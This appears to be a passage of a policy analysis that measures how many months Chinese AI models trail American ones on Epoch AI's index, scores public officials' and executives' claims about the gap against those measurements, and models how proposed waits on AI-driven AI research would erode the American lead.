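| Date | What happened | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 19, 2025 | The day before R1 | 142.7 | 133.1 | 9.6 | 7.0 |
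| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek released R1 | 142.7 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| April 16, 2025 | OpenAI released o3 | 147.1 | 139.7 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| May 28, 2025 | DeepSeek updated R1 | 147.1 | 142.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| July 25, 2025 | Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 147.5 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5 | 150.0 | 144.8 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 146.5 | 8.6 | 7.9 |
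| January 20, 2026 | A year after R1 | 155.1 | 146.5 | 8.6 | 9.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 cut the lag by more than two-thirds in a day, but most of that reduction had disappeared a year later, on January 20, 2026. The lag had risen partly because that date fell just before the release of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A week later, that model reduced the lag to 7.6 months, still over three months longer than R1's.

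The daily lag averaged 6.4 months that year, a little under the long-run average, and it was longer again in 2026. R1 didn't begin a steady decline in the lag on this index, and the largest fall had come earlier, between May and November 2024.

The gap also widened after R1 in Arena's ratings and in the LessWrong comparison of open-weight and closed models, where it was smallest around January 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was smallest in July 2025, when a model from Alibaba came closer than R1 had. GPT-5 widened the gap again 13 days later, and the difference between R1's gap and the Alibaba model's is much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

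Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which an American lab finds a new way to improve models and jumps ahead, then other labs work out what it did and catch up. By their count, open-weight models took eight and a half months to match the first reasoning models, but only about five to six months to match the first models that worked reliably as agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each cycle.

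That trend is based on three cycles, and it depends on which model starts each cycle and which tests define it. It is also compatible with a steady average lag, because followers can copy each breakthrough faster than the last and stay just as far behind if breakthroughs come more often. According to the same article, OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the latest cycle, compared with 120 days between frontier releases in the previous cycle.

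Raschka's counts are the best evidence for a lasting change, since Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro both had shorter lags than R1 when their weights were released. But those models came out at least a year and a half after R1 and depended on much that Moonshot had done in the meantime.

Liang was less optimistic about China's AI industry than many Americans had been in January 2025. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that he put the industry six to 18 months behind that of the US, mainly because it lacked computing power.

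## Claims since spring 2025 compared with measurements at the time

After R1, more politicians and executives described the gap between Chinese and American models in months. That makes their claims easier to check than earlier warnings, which were often about AI in general.

### A range for each date

A claim about the lag can be tested against Epoch AI's index scores, using the best Chinese model available when the claim was made. The longest estimate of the lag is the time since the release of the last American model that set a record and that the Chinese model had matched to within a point. The shortest is the time since the release of the next American model to set a record.

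On June 10, 2025, for example, the best Chinese model was DeepSeek's May update of R1, which scored 142.0. It had matched OpenAI's o1, then 5.7 months old, but not Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 2.3 months old, so the lag was between 2.3 and 5.7 months.

In the comparison below, a claim counts as accurate if any part of its figure falls within the range, which favors people who gave wide estimates. A claim counts as too vague if no likely measurement could contradict it.

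The scores date from September 2026, so the speakers didn't have them. Epoch AI published its first estimate of open-weight models' lag based on the index in October 2025, and its seven-month average for China in January 2026. CAISI first gave a lag in months in May 2026. People who named a figure in mid-2025 had to rely mostly on individual benchmarks, older estimates and their own judgment.

### Estimates in 2025

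The executive summary of the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) begins with a quotation from an unnamed American AI executive, who dismissed talk of an 18-month American lead and said "it's closer to three months". When the committee published the report on April 16, the lag was between 3.9 and 7.1 months, so three months was slightly too short and 18 was far too long. However, the quotation is undated, and three months would have been within the range until mid-March.

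On May 8, Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman at a hearing how close China was. Altman said it was hard to tell, "but I would say not a huge amount of time", according to Fortune (2025), which could fit a lag of one month or ten. In the same answer, he called American models the best in the world. The headline of Fox Business' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman* went further, putting the US "barely ahead". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that Altman and the three other witnesses urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI.

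A month later, David Sacks estimated how far the Chinese were behind. "Maybe they're 3-6 months," he said on June 10, calling it "a very close race" and warning against too much regulation, as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. Less than three weeks earlier, the House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Abiri notes never became law. Sacks's estimate closely matches the measured range of 2.3 to 5.7 months.

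The White House later clarified that Sacks's figure applied only to models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind, according to TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast in September that China was "nanoseconds" behind, according to *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026). His remark implied that there was hardly any gap, when the best Chinese model was more than five months behind.

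On November 5 Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". He complained that American states might produce "50 new regulations" while Beijing subsidized energy for companies using Chinese chips. Later that day he repeated in a statement to Axios that China was "nanoseconds behind" and said it was vital for America to win (*Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, 2025). The statement softened his forecast without quite contradicting it, since a country can be behind now and win later. The forecast can't be tested because it has no date or definition of winning.

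President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. When the first results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "DeepSeek lags far behind, especially in cyber and software engineering", according to Tom's Hardware. "Far" is vague, but CAISI had found its widest gaps in those two fields. DeepSeek's were the only Chinese models it had tested, and it hadn't converted the gaps into months.

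### "By a lot" in January 2026

Trump said three times between January 13 and 21, 2026, that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot" or "by a tremendous amount". Tuquero checked the claim for PolitiFact and rated it "Half True" because experts put China only a few months behind.

That rating was reasonable, but it made the lead look smaller than it was that week. The evidence included Sacks's estimate of three to six months, which was seven months old by then. On January 21 the lag was 7.4 to 9.2 months, about three times as long as the 1.1 to 4.3 months on the day R1 came out. The claim is too vague to test, because whether that lag counts as "a lot" is a matter of opinion.

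Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC that Chinese models might be "only a matter of months behind" (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). Four days later, on January 20, he put the lag at six months. The lag measured that day was at least 1.4 months longer, but Moonshot's release of Kimi K2.5 a week later lowered the measured range to between 5.7 and 7.6 months.

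Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Tuquero that he expected a Chinese company to match each "best new model" from the United States in roughly six to 18 months. The best American model on Epoch AI's index at the time was GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to match it, 7.1 months later, so Sheehan was right, though the result fell near the bottom of his very wide range.

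### DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model that CAISI placed eight months behind, contains the most detailed estimate from a Chinese developer. DeepSeek wrote that the model fell "marginally short" of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concluded that its development trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months".

DeepSeek's own estimate of its lag was longer than its benchmark results alone would suggest. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both about two months old, and CAISI read DeepSeek's data as showing a lag of about two months. Readers who know only CAISI's summary could easily think DeepSeek had claimed to be two months behind, but it estimated up to three times that.

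DeepSeek also reported that in an internal test of agent work, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, then 6.8 months old, and approached Claude Opus 4.5, then 5.0 months old. This result was therefore much closer to the outside measurements than DeepSeek's results on public benchmarks were.

On Epoch AI's index, V4 Pro was 6.5 to 8.5 months behind, so even the top of DeepSeek's range was at least half a month too short. The range described China's lag better than DeepSeek's own, because Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model released the same week, was 5.2 to 6.5 months behind.

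A week earlier, Chan had told a House committee that China's top models trailed by "several months or more". That was accurate, though "or more" allowed for almost any longer gap.

### Sacks before Kimi K3

In May 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks warned that Chinese models could have advanced hacking capabilities within six months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*. The forecast was correct under any sensible definition of "advanced", because Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, was close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits.

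In June he told an interviewer, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China." He was arguing against "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models before release, and added that "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The measured lag was 5.9 to 6.6 months, near the low end of his estimate.

### Eleven days in July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, when Chinese models' lag on Epoch AI's index fell to between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Over the next 11 days, several writers declared that the American lead had nearly disappeared.

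Axios reported on July 17 that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". It noted that American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, under the title "China has caught up in frontier AI". In the South China Morning Post, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". (The article discloses that Alibaba, which had just presented a new model of its own, owns the newspaper.)

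These claims came partly from comparing K3 with particular American models. Axios said K3 had caught up with models that "defined the U.S. frontier just weeks ago", including Claude Opus 4.8, which was seven weeks old. Epoch AI's scores support that comparison, with K3 at 157.3 and Opus 4.8 at 157.7. But Opus 4.8 had never led Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level in early March, so K3 matched one company's recent flagship while still more than four months behind the frontier.

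Chinese developers often describe their position by comparing their models with specific American ones, instead of giving a gap in months. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.2, and Moonshot later compared K3 with GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. scaling01 said Moonshot's published results, "taken at face value", suggested it had caught up.

Chow's claim of "weeks" fits the Artificial Analysis index of the time, on which K3 was only about five to seven weeks behind, but it is wrong on Epoch AI's index.

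The strongest claim was a Washington Examiner headline, *China blows past America on AI* (2026). The opinion article beneath it called K3 the world's leading open-weight model but said only that China was "closing the gap". China was ahead among open-weight models, but the Commerce Department still maintained that the United States led. The United States did lead on Epoch AI's index, and CAISI had just found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking.

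Sacks was more careful than the headline writers. On July 17 he wrote that K3 was the first Chinese model to top the Frontend Code Arena and was "scoring at or near the frontier" on other benchmarks, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The Arena claim was true, but "near" is too vague to check. He called the result concerning and blamed American policies such as bans on new data centers and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release.

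ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported on September 15 that K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis ranking in about two months. The article's full headline nevertheless said that China "closes the technology gap".

### Chinese officials, academics and newspapers

Chinese assessments were as divided as American ones. In July, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that China's AI industry was six to 18 months behind. In September, the company wrote in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that V4.1-Flash was "substantially closing the gap" with the best closed models, but it did not estimate how much of the gap remained. It based this claim partly on a software engineering benchmark where V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of tasks, compared with 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 0.2-point lead on one test is very weak evidence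 about the overall gap.

On October 9 the state-run newspaper China Daily quoted Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and had been about two to three months behind since its breakthrough. Both figures exaggerate the change. The lag was about seven months just before DeepSeek released R1, and the longest lag since 2023 was 14 months. Two to three months was a fair estimate for the day R1 came out, but too low for October 2026. The index has no published score for some of the Chinese models from that autumn. If none of them matched GPT-5.5 Pro before Kimi K3.1 Pro did later in October, the lag was 5.6 to 8.1 months.

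China Daily also reported less optimistic views than Zhang's. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, called Chinese models "broadly comparable" with leading foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. Tang Jie, also of Tsinghua, said that China still had to catch up in high-end chips and fundamental AI architecture. Both reservations fit the outside tests better than the newspaper's headline figure of a 3% gap does.

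In August, after US lawmakers asked the delivery company DoorDash about its use of Chinese models, another state newspaper, the Global Times, cited Chinese experts who saw in the US "a deep worry of losing its sci-tech hegemony" (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). Benchmarks can't test a claim about American motives.

### The House committees on hacking

The DoorDash request was part of an investigation by two House committees. In July one of the chairmen, Andrew Garbarino, told CNBC that the Chinese Communist Party was "racing to close the gap" in abilities that matter for cybersecurity (Slashdot). His remark describes an effort without measuring its success.

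In their final report, published on November 20, the committees wrote that the assumption that Chinese models were "safely six months behind" no longer held in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their main evidence was GLM-5.3, which they compared with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release.

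The measurements narrowly support this claim. Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag in hacking range from about four to seven months, so it was no longer safe to assume a lag of at least six months. But the evidence dated from August and September. By the time the committees published, Mythos Preview was more than seven months old, so comparing it with GLM-5.3 alone no longer showed a lag under six months.

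### The claims and the measured lags

The table contains one entry for each speaker and claim, leaving out repetitions. Lags come from Epoch AI's index unless the entry says otherwise.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Request or setting | Measured lag in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 16, 2025 | Unnamed American AI executive | Lead is "closer to three months" | House report on DeepSeek as a threat | 3.9 to 7.1 | Slightly too close |
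| May 8, 2025 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Ahead by "not a huge amount of time" | Light regulation | 4.7 to 7.8 | Too vague |
| June 10, 2025 | David Sacks, White House adviser | Three to six months | Light regulation | 2.3 to 5.7 | Accurate |
| September 25, 2025 | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | "Nanoseconds" behind | Podcast | 5.3 to 5.8 | Too close |
| October 1, 2025 | Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | DeepSeek "lags far behind" | Avoiding foreign AI | 5.5 to 6.0 | Too vague |
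| November 5, 2025 | Jensen Huang | "China is going to win" | Complaint about state regulation | 6.7 to 7.2 | Too vague |
| January 13–21, 2026 | President Trump | Leading "by a lot" | Interview and speeches | 7.4 to 9.2 on January 21 | Too vague |
| January 20, 2026 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Six months | Interview | 7.4 to 9.2 | Slightly too close |
| January 2026 | Matt Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment | Best new model matched in six to 18 months | Answer to a fact-checker | 7.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro | Accurate |
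| April 16, 2026 | Kyle Chan, Brookings Institution | "Several months or more" | House testimony | 4.9 to 6.3 | Accurate |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | Three to six months | Technical report | 6.5 to 8.5 for V4 Pro | Slightly too close |
| May 2026 | David Sacks, former White House adviser | Advanced hacking within six months | Television interview | Happened in August | Accurate |
| June 2026 | David Sacks | Six to nine months | No "FDA for AI" | 5.9 to 6.6 | Accurate |
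| July 2026 | Liang Wenfeng, head of DeepSeek | Six to 18 months | Remarks on lack of computing power | 4.4 to 7.9 | Accurate |
| July 17, 2026 | David Sacks | "At or near the frontier" | Light regulation | 4.4 to 5.3 | Too vague |
| July 17, 2026 | Axios | American lead is "gone" | News report | 4.4 to 5.3 | Too close |
| July 2026 | Ryan Fedasiuk, American Enterprise Institute | China "has caught up" | Think tank report | 4.4 to 5.8 | Too close |
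| July 22, 2026 | Vincent Chow, South China Morning Post | Lead down to "weeks" | News report | 4.6 to 5.5 | Too close |
| July 2026 | Andrew Garbarino, House committee chairman | "Racing to close the gap" | Scrutiny of Chinese models | 4.4 to 7.9 | Too vague |
| July 27, 2026 | Washington Examiner | China "blows past America" | Against limits on open models | 4.7 to 5.7 | Too close |
| August 2, 2026 | Global Times | US fears losing its "hegemony" | Against scrutiny of Chinese models | A lag can't test it | Too vague |
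| August 13, 2026 | Ro Khanna, House Democrat | "Potentially only 3-6 months" | More published CAISI tests | 5.3 to 6.2 | Accurate |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | "Substantially closing the gap" | Technical report | Scores incomplete | Too vague |
| October 9, 2026 | Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | Two to three months | Comment to state newspaper | 5.6 to 8.1, estimated | Too close |
| October 9, 2026 | Yu Xiaohui, former academy president | "Broadly comparable" in basics | Comment to state newspaper | 5.6 to 8.1, estimated | Too vague |
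| November 20, 2026 | Two House committees | Not "safely six months behind" in hacking | American alternatives to Chinese models | 4 to 7 for GLM-5.3, hacking tests | Accurate |

Of the 26 claims, eight are accurate, nine make China look closer than it was and nine are too vague to test. These are prominent statements and not a random sample, so the proportions don't apply to everything people said about the race.

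Speakers who named a number of months were usually about right. Of the 11 who did, seven were accurate, three missed by less than a month and a half, and only Zhang was far off. Of the 15 claims without a number of months, only Chan's was accurate.

No claim in the table overstates the American lead, partly because of how the claims are worded. "Caught up" and "gone" imply a gap of about zero, which a measurement can refute. "By a lot" and "far behind" have no fixed meaning, so claims that use them are classed as vague, however boastful they are. Another reason is the generous rule for wide ranges. Sheehan, Liang and Sacks in June 2026 would all have overstated the lead if judged by the midpoint of their estimates.

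The verdicts on Hassabis's and DeepSeek's estimates are also fragile, since each depends on about a twentieth of a point on the index. In each case the Chinese model fell just over one point short of a record-setting American model. With a tolerance of 1.1 points, both estimates would count as accurate.

### Whether the figures follow the evidence or the policy

Abiri argues that officials and AI companies strategically use the race to argue for deregulation. The table includes several examples of people who said the American lead was small while calling for light regulation. But people can have an interest in a claim without making it for that reason. A better test is whether their estimates change when the measurements change.

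Sacks's estimates changed with the measured lag. In January 2025, just after R1's release, he put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, and he repeated that figure in June. By June 2026 the measured lag had grown, and he raised his estimate to six to nine months, although a smaller number would have made his warning sound more urgent. After K3 shortened the lag, he described China as closer again. He wanted light regulation throughout, so the size of the lead seems to have had little influence on his policy.

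Trump's remarks also shifted in the same direction as the measurements. He called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" in January 2025, and the lag was about three times as long when he boasted about the American lead a year later. He may also have boasted because a large lead makes chip sales to China look less risky. His administration allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips there on January 13, the day of his first boast. Both explanations fit, and we can't tell them apart from his words alone.

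Huang's statements are the clearest example of claims that didn't follow the measurements. In September 2025 and again in November, he said China was "nanoseconds" behind, though the lag had grown by more than a month in between. On November 5 his emphasis shifted within hours from China winning to America needing to win, and no new model or test result explains the shift. His motive may have been commercial, since Nvidia sells chips to American companies and wants to sell more to Chinese ones, but his words don't prove it. He may just like the phrase, or he may have been thinking of energy, chips and software developers as well as models.

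DeepSeek reported a longer lag for V4 than its benchmark results implied, even though a company that wants customers has a reason to look close to the frontier. But reporting a longer lag could help a Chinese company avoid new American restrictions. If a company's interests can explain both a short lag and a long one, they are not evidence of how DeepSeek arrived at its estimate.

People also used opposite descriptions of the gap to argue for the same policy. Lutnick warned Americans against relying on Chinese models because he said they were far behind, while the House committees warned against the models partly because they saw them as so close to American ones.

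## Whether a small lag means there is a race, and what it implies for pausing

Chinese models might trail by the same few months whether Beijing is racing the United States to AGI or Chinese companies only want to sell good software. So evidence of a race has to come from what Chinese officials and companies plan, fund and build.

### The argument that the race is a fiction

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known case against the race story in a book chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". He disputes the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and to use it to gain lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

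The story depends on three premises about technology. AI must be able to speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows. A lead in AI must produce a lead in other fields, above all weapons. And beyond some point, the leader must be able to keep its advantage permanently. Ó hÉigeartaigh treats these as assumptions but doesn't dismiss them. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will one day let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely.

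Other writers disagree about that last premise. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, calls the contest "genuinely first-past-the-post". Benchmarks can't settle the question, because it concerns AI that nobody has built.

The story also depends on Beijing seeing AI this way and trying to get there first. This premise is the easiest to check, and there is little evidence for it. The AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. A state program to build AGI would probably require gathering the country's computing power in one place, and the government hasn't done that.

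Some of the early evidence for a race was also poor. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch, Transformer reports, citing the New Yorker.

Many of these critics work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The Transformer article is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also doubt that a race to AGI is under way, but they are two of the three people who wrote the article by Rendall and colleagues.

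### What Chinese policy aims at

Kyle Chan separately reached a similar view of Chinese policy, testifying in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for AGI. They want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government offices. Chan described China as running several other races: to make models cheaper to run, to get more people using them and to build AI into physical products. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

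Beijing's delay in approving the Nvidia H200 chips held in Hong Kong fits this account. A government that thought it was in a sprint to AGI would probably have let them in. Beijing may have been protecting Chinese chipmakers instead, which makes sense if it expects the competition to last for decades.

Chinese policy could still harm the United States. Chan also testified that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack and defense, and a country can pursue military AI without believing that AI development is a race to a single endpoint.

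### Replies to the fiction argument

The best reply is that companies build the models, not ministries. Chan and Transformer acknowledge that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and Transformer adds Zhipu, now Z.ai. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive has made AGI the company's primary objective. The companies' aims probably affect the lag more than the AI+ Initiative does, since their researchers decide what to train.

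Transformer answers that these companies spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending can reflect a lack of money and chips as much as a lack of ambition. A better answer is that Chinese scientists disagree about what AGI is. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both think it needs a body that can act in the physical world, so a lab that shares their view has a different goal from OpenAI's.

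The second reply is state support, which is strongest for chips. Chan himself compares China's chip program to the Manhattan Project, and the latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. In chips, the Chinese government does behave as if it were racing. A domestic supply of advanced chips would be useful for robots and hospitals, but just as useful for AGI if the government later decided to pursue it.

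A third reply is that China could overtake the United States without meaning to race. Moonshot and Z.ai need customers, and they win them by releasing better models. A Chinese company could gain a decisive lead while selling coding tools, and Beijing could then take control of the company, but only if the premises about technology are right. Peaceful intentions today therefore wouldn't reassure someone who accepts those premises.

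Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that the Chinese government is not currently racing to superintelligence. His argument is much weaker against the claim that Chinese companies are competing hard with American ones, and the measurements support that claim.

### Whether talk of a race can start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of a race dangerous partly because it could come true. If American officials believe in a race, they may tighten export controls and avoid safety rules that would slow American companies. Chinese officials may then conclude that the United States is seeking dominance and start racing in self-defense. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race even if it isn't racing now.

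Chips provide the best evidence that something like this can happen. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the American chip controls partly to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins. According to Chan, the controls sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese government and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. But China had already set out in 2014 to lead the world in chips by 2030, so the controls sped up an existing project. Chinese officials were also reacting to the loss of chip supplies, and they might not have responded to speeches alone.

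There is no comparable evidence for AGI. American politicians and executives had been talking about a race for years when China adopted the AI+ Initiative, and the initiative still left AGI out. A secret program wouldn't appear in a public plan, but the public record so far counts against the idea that such talk would push China into a race for AGI.

Race talk does seem to make trust harder. In 2025 the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference complained that the plan undercut people in China who wanted safety rules. Calls for restraint can also look hostile. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged AI companies to slow down. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*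 (Qi, 2026) saw this as an attempt to contain China. They had some reason to, because Amodei's plan combined talks with Beijing and continued export controls.

The two governments have still cooperated a little. Worries about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi that autumn, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) notes with approval that the White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

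### The cost of one wait

In that second essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposes a legal speed limit on using AI to build better AI. A company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

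Whether the United States can afford such a wait depends on the forward lag, the time China still needs to reach the present American level. As a worst case, suppose American progress stops completely during the wait. The remaining lead is then

R = L − s × w

where L is the lead before the wait, w is the length of the wait and s is the follower's speed as a multiple of the leader's usual speed. Everything is in months of progress at the leader's usual speed, with 30 days to a month.

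Leads of three, five and eight months cover most of the estimates for 2026. In early December, Raschka found that the best open-weight model trailed by about three months. Kimi K3 trailed by roughly five months on Epoch AI's index at release, and CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind. These lags are backward-looking, so using them for L assumes that China would cover the same ground at the pace the United States did. A negative result means China is ahead.

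| Lead before the wait | Length of wait | Lead left if China keeps its pace (s = 1) | If China speeds up (s = 1.5) | If China slows (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60 days | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 months | 90 days | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 months | 60 days | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 months | 90 days | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 months | 60 days | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 months | 90 days | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

At an unchanged pace, a 90-day halt uses up the whole of a three-month lead but less than half of an eight-month one.

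The published lag wouldn't show this loss at first, so anyone watching the usual indexes during a pause could think the American lead hadn't shrunk. If American developers had a five-month lead and halted for three months, the best Chinese model at the end of the halt would match an American model released two months before the halt began. That American model would by then be five months old, so the measured lag would still be five months, although China would need only two more months to reach the frontier. The lag would drop to two months only after Chinese models passed the level at which the Americans had stopped.

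A complete halt is also much harsher than Amodei's proposal, under which a company could keep doing research with its older models and human staff while it waited. The American frontier depends on several companies, and if they waited at different times, one could advance while another waited.

### What could change the follower's pace

China might speed up by giving one lab a much larger share of the country's chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated computing power matters more than national totals, and that China had enough chips to match a training cluster of about 100,000. American sites have since grown far larger, and Colossus 2 has a million or more H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk estimated that China had 2.8 million, including rented ones, so Beijing would need over a third of them to match that one site.

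Parrack (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a rival who steals a model's weights could erase most of the lead overnight. The lead would then disappear whether or not American companies had waited. Parrack therefore counts the time to improve security as a benefit of going slower.

The proposed wait might even help a follower directly. It would limit how American developers use a new model themselves, but they could presumably still sell access to it. A Chinese lab with hidden accounts could then use the model for research or distillation before its developer was allowed to.

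A pause could also slow China down, but only once its labs ran out of newer American models to learn from. A lab eight months behind would still have eight months of American advances to copy, so a 90-day wait would hardly slow it, while a lab one month behind would soon have to make advances on its own. The slower pace in the table is therefore more plausible for a long pause, or for a follower that has nearly caught up, than for a single short wait.

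### Why repeated waits add up

Amodei's wait would apply again to every new model with much greater capabilities. When a wait ends, the leader starts moving again, but so does the follower, which has been moving all along. If both then progress at the same speed, the leader never regains the lost time, and after n waits the lead is

R = L − n × w

An eight-month lead would run out during the third complete halt if each halt lasted 90 days, and at the end of the fourth if each lasted 60.

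Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait of its own. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants AI development to stop, considers this absurdly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might come between the start of runaway self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits, one for each generation, would total 84 days. Waits of 60 days would total a year, and waits of 90 days would total 18 months, longer than China's longest lag on Epoch AI's index since 2023.

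The leader can avoid these losses only by progressing faster between halts. If a company finishes a major model every 180 days and halts for 90 of them, it works half the time, so it must progress twice as fast as the follower while working to hold its lead. With a 60-day halt it must be 1.5 times as fast, and with a 14-day halt about 1.08 times.

Parrack thinks American labs could come close to the highest of these speeds. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The record since 2023 suggests a smaller advantage, because the lag kept returning to about seven months instead of growing steadily. Parrack's figure doesn't seem to account for how much easier it is to follow than to lead.

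In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay without assuming complete halts. He supposes that waits of 60 to 90 days apply to every improvement from January 2027. In his group's model, the full automation of AI research then arrives about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives 3.5 to 5 months later.

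| Lead at the start | Lead left when AI fully automates AI research | Lead left when AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | −0.5 to −2 |
| 5 months | 3 | 1.5 to 0 |
| 8 months | 6 | 4.5 to 3 |

The table subtracts Lifland's delays from each lead and assumes that China doesn't wait and keeps its pace. The delays are medians with wide uncertainty, but they show that the lost lead adds up even when research continues during the waits. The length of a pause can also be a poor guide to how much of the lead it loses. Anthropic is delaying one stage of training its next model by six weeks, and Lifland's model estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low.

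If both countries paused for the same length of time, the American lead would stay the same, however many times they paused. By this arithmetic, an agreement to pause together becomes more valuable as the pauses get longer.

### How one lag supports opposite policies

In September House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its edge over China, Qi reports. A short lag seems to support him, since a small lead would soon be gone. But his conclusion needs more than the lag:

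- China would carry on while the United States stopped.
- Falling behind would do serious harm that the United States couldn't later undo.
- The country that got there first could control what it had built.
- The danger of being second is greater than the danger of going too fast.

The weakest premise is that Americans will keep control of AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume this control will last if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. He also asks which abilities a country is supposed to lead in, and for how long.

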